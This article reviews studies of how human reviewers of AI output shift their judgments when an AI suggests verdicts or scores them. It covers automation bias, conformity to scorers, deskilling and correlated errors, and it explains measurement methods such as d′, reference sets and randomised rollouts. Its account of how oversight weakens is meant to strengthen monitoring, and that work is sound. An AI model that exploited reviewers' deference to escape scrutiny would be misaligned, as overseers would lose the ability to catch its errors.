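# How human overseers change their judgments when AI assists and scores them

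## Who oversees whom, and what can change

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring a system's operation and output, and of intervening when professional judgment, an established standard or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer and less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. AI developers also depend on it, since they pay people to rate, label and review their models' output.

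AI now suggests answers to human overseers before they decide, and grades their answers afterward. People adjust to both the suggestions and the grades, which can make their oversight better or worse.

### A reviewer pool and three AI systems

Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot under written rules that forbid, among other things, invented prices, medical advice and talking down to customers. Reviewers read a sample of the chatbot's replies and mark each one "violation" or "no violation". A second AI system, the assistant, reads every reply beforehand and displays a suggested verdict. A third, the scorer, compares the reviewers' finished verdicts with its own and turns the rate of agreement into a monthly quality score. When the scorer's confidence is high, the company also replaces the reviewer's verdict with the scorer's and notifies the reviewer.

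The company has thereby introduced three different things, which people often lump together as "AI in the review process".

AI assistance reaches reviewers before their verdict is final and changes what they know, or think they know, about the reply they are judging. AI scoring happens afterwards or in the background. Reviewers who never see how the AI scorer judged a particular reply learn nothing about that reply from the scoring, but they do learn that some verdicts are rewarded more than others. Correction overturns a verdict the reviewer has already given, so it changes the consequences of a mistake. Reviewers may see less need for care if they expect the system to repair their errors, or more if they find being reversed embarrassing.

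Research on assistance therefore can't simply replace research on the other two. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) makes this point using professional tennis, where players can appeal a line call to a camera system. Officials never see the camera's reading before they make a call, yet their close calls shifted once appeals became possible. The prospect of review was enough to cause the shift, although the tennis data can't show whether review by a human would have had the same effect.

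In real deployments the three usually occur together and can reinforce each other. If the company builds its assistant and its scorer on the same model, a reviewer who copies every suggestion will earn a near-perfect score.

### Terms for what changes in a reviewer's judgment

*Sensitivity* is how well an overseer tells bad cases from good ones, regardless of how readily they flag cases overall. A reviewer with high sensitivity flags most of the replies that contain an invented price and few of those that don't. *Criterion* is how much evidence an overseer needs before flagging a case. Two reviewers may notice the same things in a faintly patronising reply, but one flags it on suspicion while the other would flag only something blatant. They differ in criterion but may be equally sensitive. An organisation can calculate both from the share of violations a reviewer catches and the share of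 clean replies the reviewer flags by mistake.

*Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem the machine missed, when checking for oneself would have revealed the error. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong instruction, as when the assistant marks a harmless reply as medical advice and the reviewer agrees. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when the assistant passes an invented price and a reviewer who would otherwise have checked the price list doesn't.

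Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In a smaller study of ten breast-screening readers, median sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Both studies included far more AI errors than would occur in a clinic, so they show that AI errors can mislead readers but provide little evidence of how large the effect usually is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

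*Anchoring* is the pull of a first value or label on a later judgment. Suppose the assistant rates a violation "low severity". A reviewer who reads the reply closely and disagrees might still settle on "medium", when they would have chosen "high" without seeing the label. Anchoring can also steer what people look for. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), students probed a shopping chatbot for failures with the help of AI-written test prompts, and one participant recalled later writing their own prompts "that followed a similar style".

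*Conformity* is giving the answer one expects the scorer to give instead of one's own. For example, a reviewer is sure that a reply contains medical advice but marks "no violation" because the reply carries a disclaimer and the reviewer has learned that the scorer lets such replies through. In the company's records this looks exactly like automation bias, but it needs a different remedy, because training in how to spot errors won't help a reviewer who already knows the right answer.

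*Reactivity* is the broader term for any change in behaviour caused by being measured. It includes conformity, hurrying through long conversations because the scorer counts cases per hour, and leaving ambiguous replies for a colleague. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote captions believing that either ChatGPT or a person would grade them. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions. ChatGPT gave higher marks to captions written for a human grader, while the students gave higher marks to those written for ChatGPT. Naming the grader was enough to change the work. However, the participants were writing captions, not overseeing anything.

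### Four ways oversight can get worse

The simplest change is *more errors*, meaning reviewers get more verdicts wrong than they used to. A company can see this directly if it knows the right answer for at least some replies.

Oversight can also settle into a more harmful mix of errors even as overall accuracy rises. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies break a rule. Unaided, the reviewers catch 40 of the 50 and wrongly flag 60 clean replies, which makes 70 errors and an accuracy of 93%. With the assistant, they wrongly flag only 20 clean replies but catch only 30 violations, which makes 40 errors and an accuracy of 96%. Accuracy has improved, but the number of violations that reach customers has doubled from 10 to 20. In this example, the reviewers' sensitivity (their ability to tell good replies from bad) is about the same as before, but they have become less willing to flag.

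Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift in the opposite direction. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations said "present" on less evidence than people working alone. A third group, which got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, required roughly as much evidence as people working alone. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling whether the theme was present, but they required no more or less evidence before saying so. Word puzzles are very different from rule violations, but the result still matters for evaluating tools, because measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change.

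A third kind of damage is *errors shared with the AI being checked*. A human check is useful when the human is right and the machine is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that human committees made correct safety judgments 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%, but they often made errors on different items. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. Someone who always knew whether to believe the humans or the AI would have been right on 78 to 79% of items. Reviewers who drift towards the assistant's answers reduce this potential gain, even if their own accuracy stays the same.

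The danger is greatest when the assistant resembles the system under review. In the study by Park and colleagues, AI help raised the average share of test prompts that exposed a failure from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the auditors also entered the same failure category as the AI detector on 264 of the 275 turns it flagged, and submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. The AI helpers and the shopping chatbot under review all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5. The detector may well have been right most of the time, and the study did not test whether the models shared blind spots. If they do, auditors who submit AI-drafted reports unedited will not catch the resulting errors.

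AI assistance can make people's mistakes less alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), AI help during the task raised individual accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5% and lowered a measure of overlap between participants' errors from 47.1 to 25.7. That measure compares participants only with one another, so it doesn't show how often they and the AI were both wrong.

The last change is *lost ability to judge unaided*, which does not show while the assistant is running. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a month-long study of 67 people judging news items, accuracy rose by an average of 21% during sessions with AI, but unaided performance on new items had fallen 15.3% by week four. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that the study had no group working without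 AI over the same weeks, so fatigue could explain some of the fall.

Studies of colonoscopy conflict on whether using AI erodes endoscopists' skill. A before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews found that Polish endoscopists detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use, and found no significant change after the AI was removed. The Norwegian trial has the better design for this question, but it included few endoscopists, and several of the less experienced ones did few procedures in the last phase. Loss of skill remains unproven, but the risk is worth testing for.

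How far people's ability to catch errors declines depends on what their organisation does with the time automation saves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an employer that decides how much unaided practice to pay for. In the paper's numerical illustration, 99.3% of errors are detected while the best automated checker is working, compared with 86.8% for the weakest. The employer with the best checker sees no reason to fund practice, so when the checker first fails, the employer's staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff who had the weakest checker. These figures come from a model with chosen inputs, but they show that such a decline can happen without carelessness, since the employer in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it.

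### Where the verdicts go

The company may feed a reviewer's verdict back into training, so that a missed price error becomes an example of an acceptable answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable human feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as flattery or confident misinformation.

People also use the same verdicts to evaluate the chatbot. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowdworkers AI-written suggestions for labelling tasks that allow several reasonable answers. The workers adopted the suggestions so readily that the overall distribution of labels changed. When the researchers scored a language model against those labels, its measured performance rose significantly, although the model itself had not improved.

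Human verdicts are also used to check automated judges. Jain and colleagues expect that even if developers hand all rating for training over to AI, they will still need people to help train and evaluate the AI raters. In the running example, the company decides how far to trust the assistant and the scorer by how often they agree with the reviewers. Once reviewers defer to the assistant or conform to the scorer, agreement rises even if neither system has improved, and the company may take the increase as a reason to use fewer reviewers.

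Experiments by the same team show how an average can hide the problem. Raters fact-checked sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, including 280 on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. On the sentences the AI judged correctly, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, against 71.3% for unaided raters. On the sentences it got wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled out. If the AI had been right more often and raters had behaved the same way, the average would have been higher, but they would still have done worse on the sentences the AI got wrong, which are the cases the company employs people for.

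### Where the evidence comes from

Few studies have looked directly at people who oversee AI while an AI scores them. Much of the evidence below comes from related settings, and each differs from the reviewer pool in ways that affect how well its results apply.

| Setting | What the AI does there | How it differs from the reviewer pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, labelling and auditing AI output | Shows evidence, suggested labels or draft reports | Same kind of task, but mostly short studies of assistance without AI scoring |
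| Tennis and baseball | Reviews calls and can overturn them | Precise truth, split-second calls, reversals in front of a crowd |
| Medicine | Marks suspicious areas or suggests a diagnosis | Highly trained experts who judge patients, with an AI as their aid |
| Courts | Gives judges a risk score or a recommendation | Decisions weigh values as well as facts, and the truth is often unknowable |
| Driving | Records and scores how people drive | Drivers act more than they judge, and their own safety is at stake |
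| Call centres | Scores conversations or prompts staff during them | Staff serve customers, and a call has no single correct verdict |

Human errors are much easier to measure in tennis than in bail decisions. Almog and colleagues explain that tennis cameras record where every ball lands, whether or not a player appeals, so researchers can count officials' mistakes with and without review. With bail, nobody can observe whether a defendant whom the judge detained would have returned to court. The judge may also have information the algorithm lacks, so a disagreement between them need not be a human error. The reviewer pool handles both kinds of judgment. Whether a reply invented a price can be checked against the price list, so a scorer can be right or wrong about it, as a line camera can. Judging whether a reply talks down to a customer is closer to a bail decision, and a low score may only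 mean that the reviewer and the scorer read the rule differently.

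## Measure the overseers' judgment before the AI is switched on

Once reviewers have seen the assistant's suggestion for a reply, nobody can find out how they would have judged that reply alone, but the company can run the assistant on last month's replies at any time. D'Amour (2025) draws this distinction between human and AI decisions in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. The company therefore has to collect unaided verdicts first. It can add the assistant's verdicts on the same replies later, then calculate how often reviewers working alone were right where the assistant was wrong.

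A test taken with the assistant running is a poor measure of reviewers' own judgment, because they can pass it by copying the assistant. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI floor" for the rate at which copying gets a test item right. In their model, the floor reduces what the item reveals about a person, multiplying it by one minus the ratio of the floor to the person's own chance of success. If copying succeeds 80% of the time and a reviewer succeeds 90% of the time, about a ninth of the information is left.

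### Build a reference set

A reference set is a collection of replies whose correct verdicts the company has established without relying on the reviewers it wants to measure or the AI systems it plans to introduce. If no document, such as the price list, settles a verdict, people have to decide it.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators independently labelled 120 conversations in which AI agents handled airline and retail requests, without seeing the automated verdicts. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the task, whether it had followed the policy and whether it had been right to change the customer's records or leave them alone. An AI judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of all the study's conversations, yet it passed at least 10 of the 11 in which the annotators confirmed a forbidden change. A stronger judge still passed six. A company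 that used either judge's verdicts as reference labels would have marked reviewers down for catching the violations that judge missed.

The people who decide the correct answers should not see the AI's answer before giving their own. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers checked existing labels on 200 conversations instead of labelling from scratch, and marked the existing topic correct in 94% of judgments. The labels may have been that good, but the paper acknowledges that seeing them first may have anchored the reviewers. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a safer procedure. Three reviewers examined a random sample of 400 items without seeing the model's judgments or each other's answers, and then discussed their disagreements.

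Some disagreements will survive discussion. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) passes these to a larger group of experts, and draws most of its raters from outside the group that wrote the standards. Dropping the disputed cases would leave a set that is easier than the reviewers' real work. Violations missing from the set also distort the scores. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on detecting factual errors in medical text, shows that a detector can look poor because the reference set lacks errors that the detector found. A reviewer who spots a violation the panel overlooked would also score too low, so the panel should re-examine surprising flags. It should also re-examine some replies that it passed itself. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a cardiologist rechecked a random sample of the heart tracings that most of a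 five-doctor panel had judged negative.

The company should write all this down. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies that relied on panels, and only 36% reported how the panel handled disagreements. In two of the studies, the panel gave its diagnosis without the result of the test under study, and then again with it. It is worth doing the same with the assistant's verdicts to see how far they sway the company's own experts.

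### Include the replies nobody questioned

Customer complaints and the scorer's corrections are readily available, but both give a biased sample of settled answers. Customers notice an inflated bill sooner than bad medical advice, and they never see a reply that a reviewer blocked. The scorer corrects a reviewer only when the two disagree, so its corrections omit any violation that both missed.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) show how large it can be with a hypothetical cancer scan. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and correctly cleared 58% of the patients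 without cancer. But the biopsy rates suggest that about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers (57%) and cleared 91% of the patients without cancer. Similarly, if the company mainly double-checked the replies its reviewers flagged, it would overestimate the share of bad replies they catch.

Matters get worse if a panel examines the flagged replies but the rest count as clean when nobody complains, because the two groups are then judged by different standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both measures of accuracy.

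In some fields, such as bail, nobody can recover the missing answers. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes it in child welfare, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields where it arises. The reviewer pool's missing answers can be recovered, since a panel can still read a blocked reply.

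The remedy is to send the panel a large enough random sample of everything the reviewers judged, including the replies they passed. The number of missed violations in the sample matters more than its total size. In the scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two moves the estimated catch rate from 77% to 87%. If 5% of replies break a rule, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 violations, and a measured catch rate of 80% is uncertain by about 18 points either way. With 200 violations, the margin falls to about 6 points. The company will probably have to add known violations to get that many. Reviewers may flag more readily when violations are common, so the share of violations should be the same before and after the AI is switched on.

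### Separate sensitivity from criterion

Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, as do Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory assumes that each reply gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a violation, and that the reviewer flags the reply when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity and criterion both follow from the share of violations the reviewer flags, called the hit rate, and the share of clean replies the reviewer flags, called the false-alarm rate. The standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

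d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from violations and from clean replies, in units of their spread. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell violations from clean replies. The criterion, c, is how far the reviewer's threshold for flagging is above or below the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

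Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 replies, of which 200 are violations, before the company introduces the assistant, and a matched set afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, of 200 | 160 (80%) | 180 (90%) |
| Clean replies flagged, of 800 | 80 (10%) | 160 (20%) |
| Accuracy | 88% | 82% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.84 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
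| Criterion, c | +0.22 | −0.22 |

Accuracy has dropped by six points because the reviewers now flag on less evidence, though they tell good replies from bad as well as before. The change spares customers 20 violations but adds 80 false flags, so it is worthwhile if a missed violation does more than four times the harm of a false flag. If it doesn't, the company should tell reviewers to require more evidence before flagging, rather than train them to spot violations, since their ability to do that hasn't declined.

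Real decisions can differ this way too. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors made the right decision to admit or discharge 55% of the time, against 79% for a rule that admitted everyone above a certain risk score. But the doctors admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need it and 76% of those who didn't, while the rule admitted 73% and 16%. The formulas give a d′ of about 1.6 for both (the 99% is rounded, so this is approximate), but the criterion is about −1.5 for the doctors and +0.2 for the rule. The doctors were accepting many needless admissions to avoid sending home a patient who needed to be admitted.

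The same study tested whether the doctors had useful information that the risk score lacked. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the score and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had no useful information beyond those inputs, swapping should improve the decisions about as often as it worsens them. Across 1,000 pairs, it made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. A company could run this test on pairs of replies that the assistant rates alike before deciding whether the AI may overrule anyone. Its reviewers may show a smaller advantage than the doctors did, because doctors can question the patient, while reviewers read the same text as the assistant.

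The formulas fail for a reviewer who catches all 20 violations, because z is infinite for a hit rate of 1. A common fix is to add half a case to the number flagged and one to the total, which gives 20.5 out of 21. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for violations and clean replies. Confidence ratings help to check this, because each rating level can serve as a separate threshold. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of 814 volunteers judging face matches, used a scale from "absolutely certain" that the faces showed different people to "absolutely certain" that they showed the same person, and calculated d′ and c at six thresholds.

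The two test sets also have to be equally hard. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), some analysts took image set A before training and set B after, while others did the reverse, so differences in difficulty cancelled out. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12. This suggests that the analysts had not simply learned to answer "AI" more often, even though the training had shown them 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones.

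### Introduce the AI so that its effect is visible

One measurement before the launch and one after can't separate the AI's effect from everything else that changed. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports how often seven reviewers agreed with a gold standard in two rounds of up to 400 judgments each, with calibration feedback in between. Individual reviewers' changes ranged from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 7.8, and the simple average rose from 73.6% to 77.4%. If a company had switched on an AI assistant between those rounds, it could easily have credited the assistant with the gain.

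Measuring accuracy over several periods before launch shows whether it was already changing. If accuracy was 80%, 82% and 84% in the three quarters before launch and 86% in the quarter after, the AI has probably added nothing. Researchers use a multi-year version of this comparison for baseball umpires. The company should also track the same people throughout, because dropping the weakest reviewer raises the average without improving anyone's judgment.

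A comparison group is better still, and the company can create one in several ways. One is to *assign by case*, showing the assistant's suggestion on a random half of each reviewer's replies. Each reviewer then serves as their own comparison, so even a small pool of reviewers gives fairly precise results. Random assignment also reduces the selective labels problem, which D'Amour illustrates with loans. If officers get AI advice on a random half of applications, both halves contain about the same share of people who would repay. If the advised officers lend to 20 fewer such people per 1,000 applications, they must have turned away 20 more, even though nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

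A study can instead *assign by person*, giving some reviewers the assistant on every reply and others on none. This takes more reviewers because people differ, though it helps to pair reviewers with similar baseline sensitivity and randomly choose one of each pair to get the assistant. Studies of AI scoring and correction almost always need this design because both work partly through what reviewers expect. A reviewer who knows that half of their verdicts will be scored may judge all of them differently.

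*Staggered starts* suit a company that intends to give everyone the AI eventually. With six teams, it might start two each month and compare teams that have started with teams still waiting. The order has to be random because teams that volunteer to go first may already differ from the rest. A new version of the chatbot or a rewritten rule reaches all six teams at once, so it won't be mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

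### When aiding only some cases gives the wrong answer

Assigning help by case assumes that help with one reply doesn't change how the reviewer treats another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this assumption often fails because people like to apply a consistent method. A reviewer who sees advice on only half of their cases may largely ignore it, but may come to depend on it once it comes with every case.

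In their simplest model, a person whose own view conflicts with the advice follows the advice with probability b + a × (the share of cases so far that came with advice). Suppose b is 0.2 and a is 0.6, and that in 10 of every 100 replies the assistant suggests "violation" where the reviewer alone would have passed the reply, while the two agree on the other 90.

| | Chance of following the assistant | Extra flags per 100 aided replies |
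|---|---|---|
| Trial with half of each reviewer's replies aided | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 5 |
| Full launch with every reply aided | 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 | 8 |

The trial predicts five extra flags, but the launch produces eight. If the AI's suggestions are wrong, the trial has understated the damage by more than a third. Adding cases to the trial won't fix this, because the estimate would become more precise but stay near five.

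A trial in which the AI assists with only half the cases can also overstate the effect of launching it. Raji and Liu model people who heed warnings less as warnings pile up, and people who lose trust as they see the advice fail. In both models, people respond less to the AI when it assists with every case.

The evidence for these models is thin. Raji and Liu tested them by simulation, using 1,891 cases from a trial in which one Wisconsin judge saw a risk score on every even-numbered case. Reassigning the aided cases among simulated judges changed the estimated effect up to tenfold for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another, but the simulation assumed that judges behave as the models describe. In the real data, the judge agreed with the score somewhat more on days when more cases came with one (a correlation of 0.26), which Raji and Liu call far from conclusive. The original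 trial's analysts had found no significant spillover between cases. But their test reshuffled the order of cases, which leaves the judge's overall exposure at about half, so the test could not have detected this kind of effect.

A company with enough reviewers can check this by randomising both reviewers and replies. It randomly assigns a third of reviewers to work without the assistant, a third to see it on a random half of their replies, and a third to see it on all of them. If the half-aided group follows suggestions less often than the fully aided group, the amount of exposure affects how much reviewers rely on the assistant, and the fully aided group gives the better forecast of a launch. If the half-aided group's verdicts on its unaided replies differ from those of reviewers who never see the assistant, the assistant is also influencing their judgment where it offered no advice. With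 only four or five reviewers in each group, one unusual person could produce either pattern, so the company should also compare each reviewer with their own baseline.

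## Decide when overseers see the AI's opinion

The same kind of trial can compare ways of showing the assistant's verdict. Reviewers might see it before they judge a reply, after recording their own verdict, or only when they ask for it. The company could also withhold the verdict and show only the evidence behind it, such as the matching line of the price list.

| Arrangement | What it costs | Likely error |
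|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict first | Little reviewing time, but the company never learns what the reviewer would have decided alone | Following a wrong verdict, or missing what the assistant missed |
| Reviewer's verdict first, then the AI's | A full unaided review of every reply, plus a second decision whenever the two disagree | Defending a wrong first verdict, or giving a careless one because a second chance is coming |
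| AI's verdict on request | Time for each request | Leaving mistakes uncorrected because the reviewer felt sure |
| Evidence without a verdict | Time to read and weigh the evidence | Misjudging the evidence, or overlooking what it leaves out |

Researchers have studied verdict-first displays far more than the alternatives, and much of that work comes from aviation and medicine.

### When the AI's verdict comes first

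*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

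Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, believing it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Underestimating an assistant's accuracy may therefore do little to stop reviewers from relying on it when it is wrong.

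The unaided students caught nearly all of the six unannounced events, so the aided students' misses can't have come from a lack of skill. They probably paid less attention to the gauges because following the target took constant effort and the aid announced most events. But they followed the target no better than the unaided students and found the session just as hard, so any attention they saved had no visible benefit elsewhere.

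The aid still raised the students' total score, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that unaided participants performed better, which is true of those 12 events but not of the total. At these rates, such an aid would stop being worthwhile once it failed on about a fifth of events, or sooner if the events it missed were the serious ones.

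In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. One plausible reason training helped only with commission errors is that trained people check the gauges when they receive an instruction, but have no prompt to check when the aid is silent. If the same holds for the reviewer pool, a talk on automation bias may make reviewers examine the assistant's flags more carefully, but it won't make them open the price list for a reply the assistant has passed. Adding a second reviewer who sees the same suggestion may not help either.

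### Does experience protect people?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues compared mammogram readers at three levels of experience. Each of the 50 mammograms came with a suggested grade. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Moderately experienced readers gave the correct grade 81.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong, a gap almost as wide as the novices'. The gap was narrower among the most experienced readers, but still 37 percentage points.

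These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Every mammogram carried a suggestion, so the gaps compare right advice with wrong advice and include the help readers got from the right advice as well as the damage from the wrong. Inexperienced readers may also have had reason to defer. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, they rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

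*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the harm better, because its nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected, especially since experts in the mammography study were affected.

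The company should be careful about who it counts as experienced, because someone with ten years in customer service may still be new to judging whether a reply is medical advice under the company's rules.

### When the overseers are checking AI output

AI suggestions also help raters of AI output mainly when the AI is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited over 420 members of the public for tasks that included checking facts, reading long documents and detecting deception. On 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, some raters saw its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy was 28.4% for unaided raters, 38.3% for those with suggestions and 37.7% for the AI alone. But the suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3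 points where it was wrong. Raters also anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested a version designed to weaken that anchor. Raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, without the AI's confidence or ranking. When the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the correct candidate only 11% of the time in one dataset on deception and 16% in one on values, which is worse than picking at random. Since raters couldn't see which answer the AI ranked first, something in the wrong answers or their explanations must have persuaded them, and shuffling the order did not remove that effect.

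In the same study, three-person committees looked at questions the AI got wrong. They were right on 36.7% when they worked unaided and on 20.6% when they saw candidate answers. A second method split each task into smaller questions and left the uncertain ones to the rater, and accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. One reason may be that the AI usually left raters little to do. In one dataset it filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. On questions the AI got right, the two methods raised accuracy by 7.3 and 11.5 points. The researchers caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

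Both methods also made raters less likely to call an AI agent's detailed plan unsafe. Accuracy on unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with split tasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

### Verdicts, explanations, confidence values and bare evidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer the most detailed comparison of what to show overseers. Their fact-checking assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence value. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each, either worked without the assistant or saw some part of its output. The table gives results for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

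| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than unaided |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than unaided |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly higher than unaided | Significantly lower than unaided |
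| Verdict alone | Significantly higher than unaided | Lower, but not significantly |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, not significantly different |
| Search results alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Search results with selected quotations were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Raters could use the assistant's research without adopting its conclusion. However, this display significantly outperformed only two of the other forms of help, so the ranking of displays is less certain. Quotations can mislead raters if the assistant picks the wrong ones, although in this experiment they did no measurable harm when the assistant's verdict was wrong.

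Explanations seem to have made correct verdicts more useful and wrong ones more persuasive. Raters who saw a wrong verdict with a confidence value still did worse than raters with no help, even though every value on these sentences was 62% or lower. The AI was choosing between two verdicts, so 50% confidence is a coin toss. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias, but the mammography study did not test this, and the fact-checking results give little reason to rely on it.

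Warnings and bonuses did not solve the problem. Every assisted rater in the fact-checking study saw warnings that the AI's output could mislead. Some raters could also earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters, even with the bonus on offer. (Holding people accountable for their decisions is a separate remedy, and its effect depends on what the organisation rewards.)

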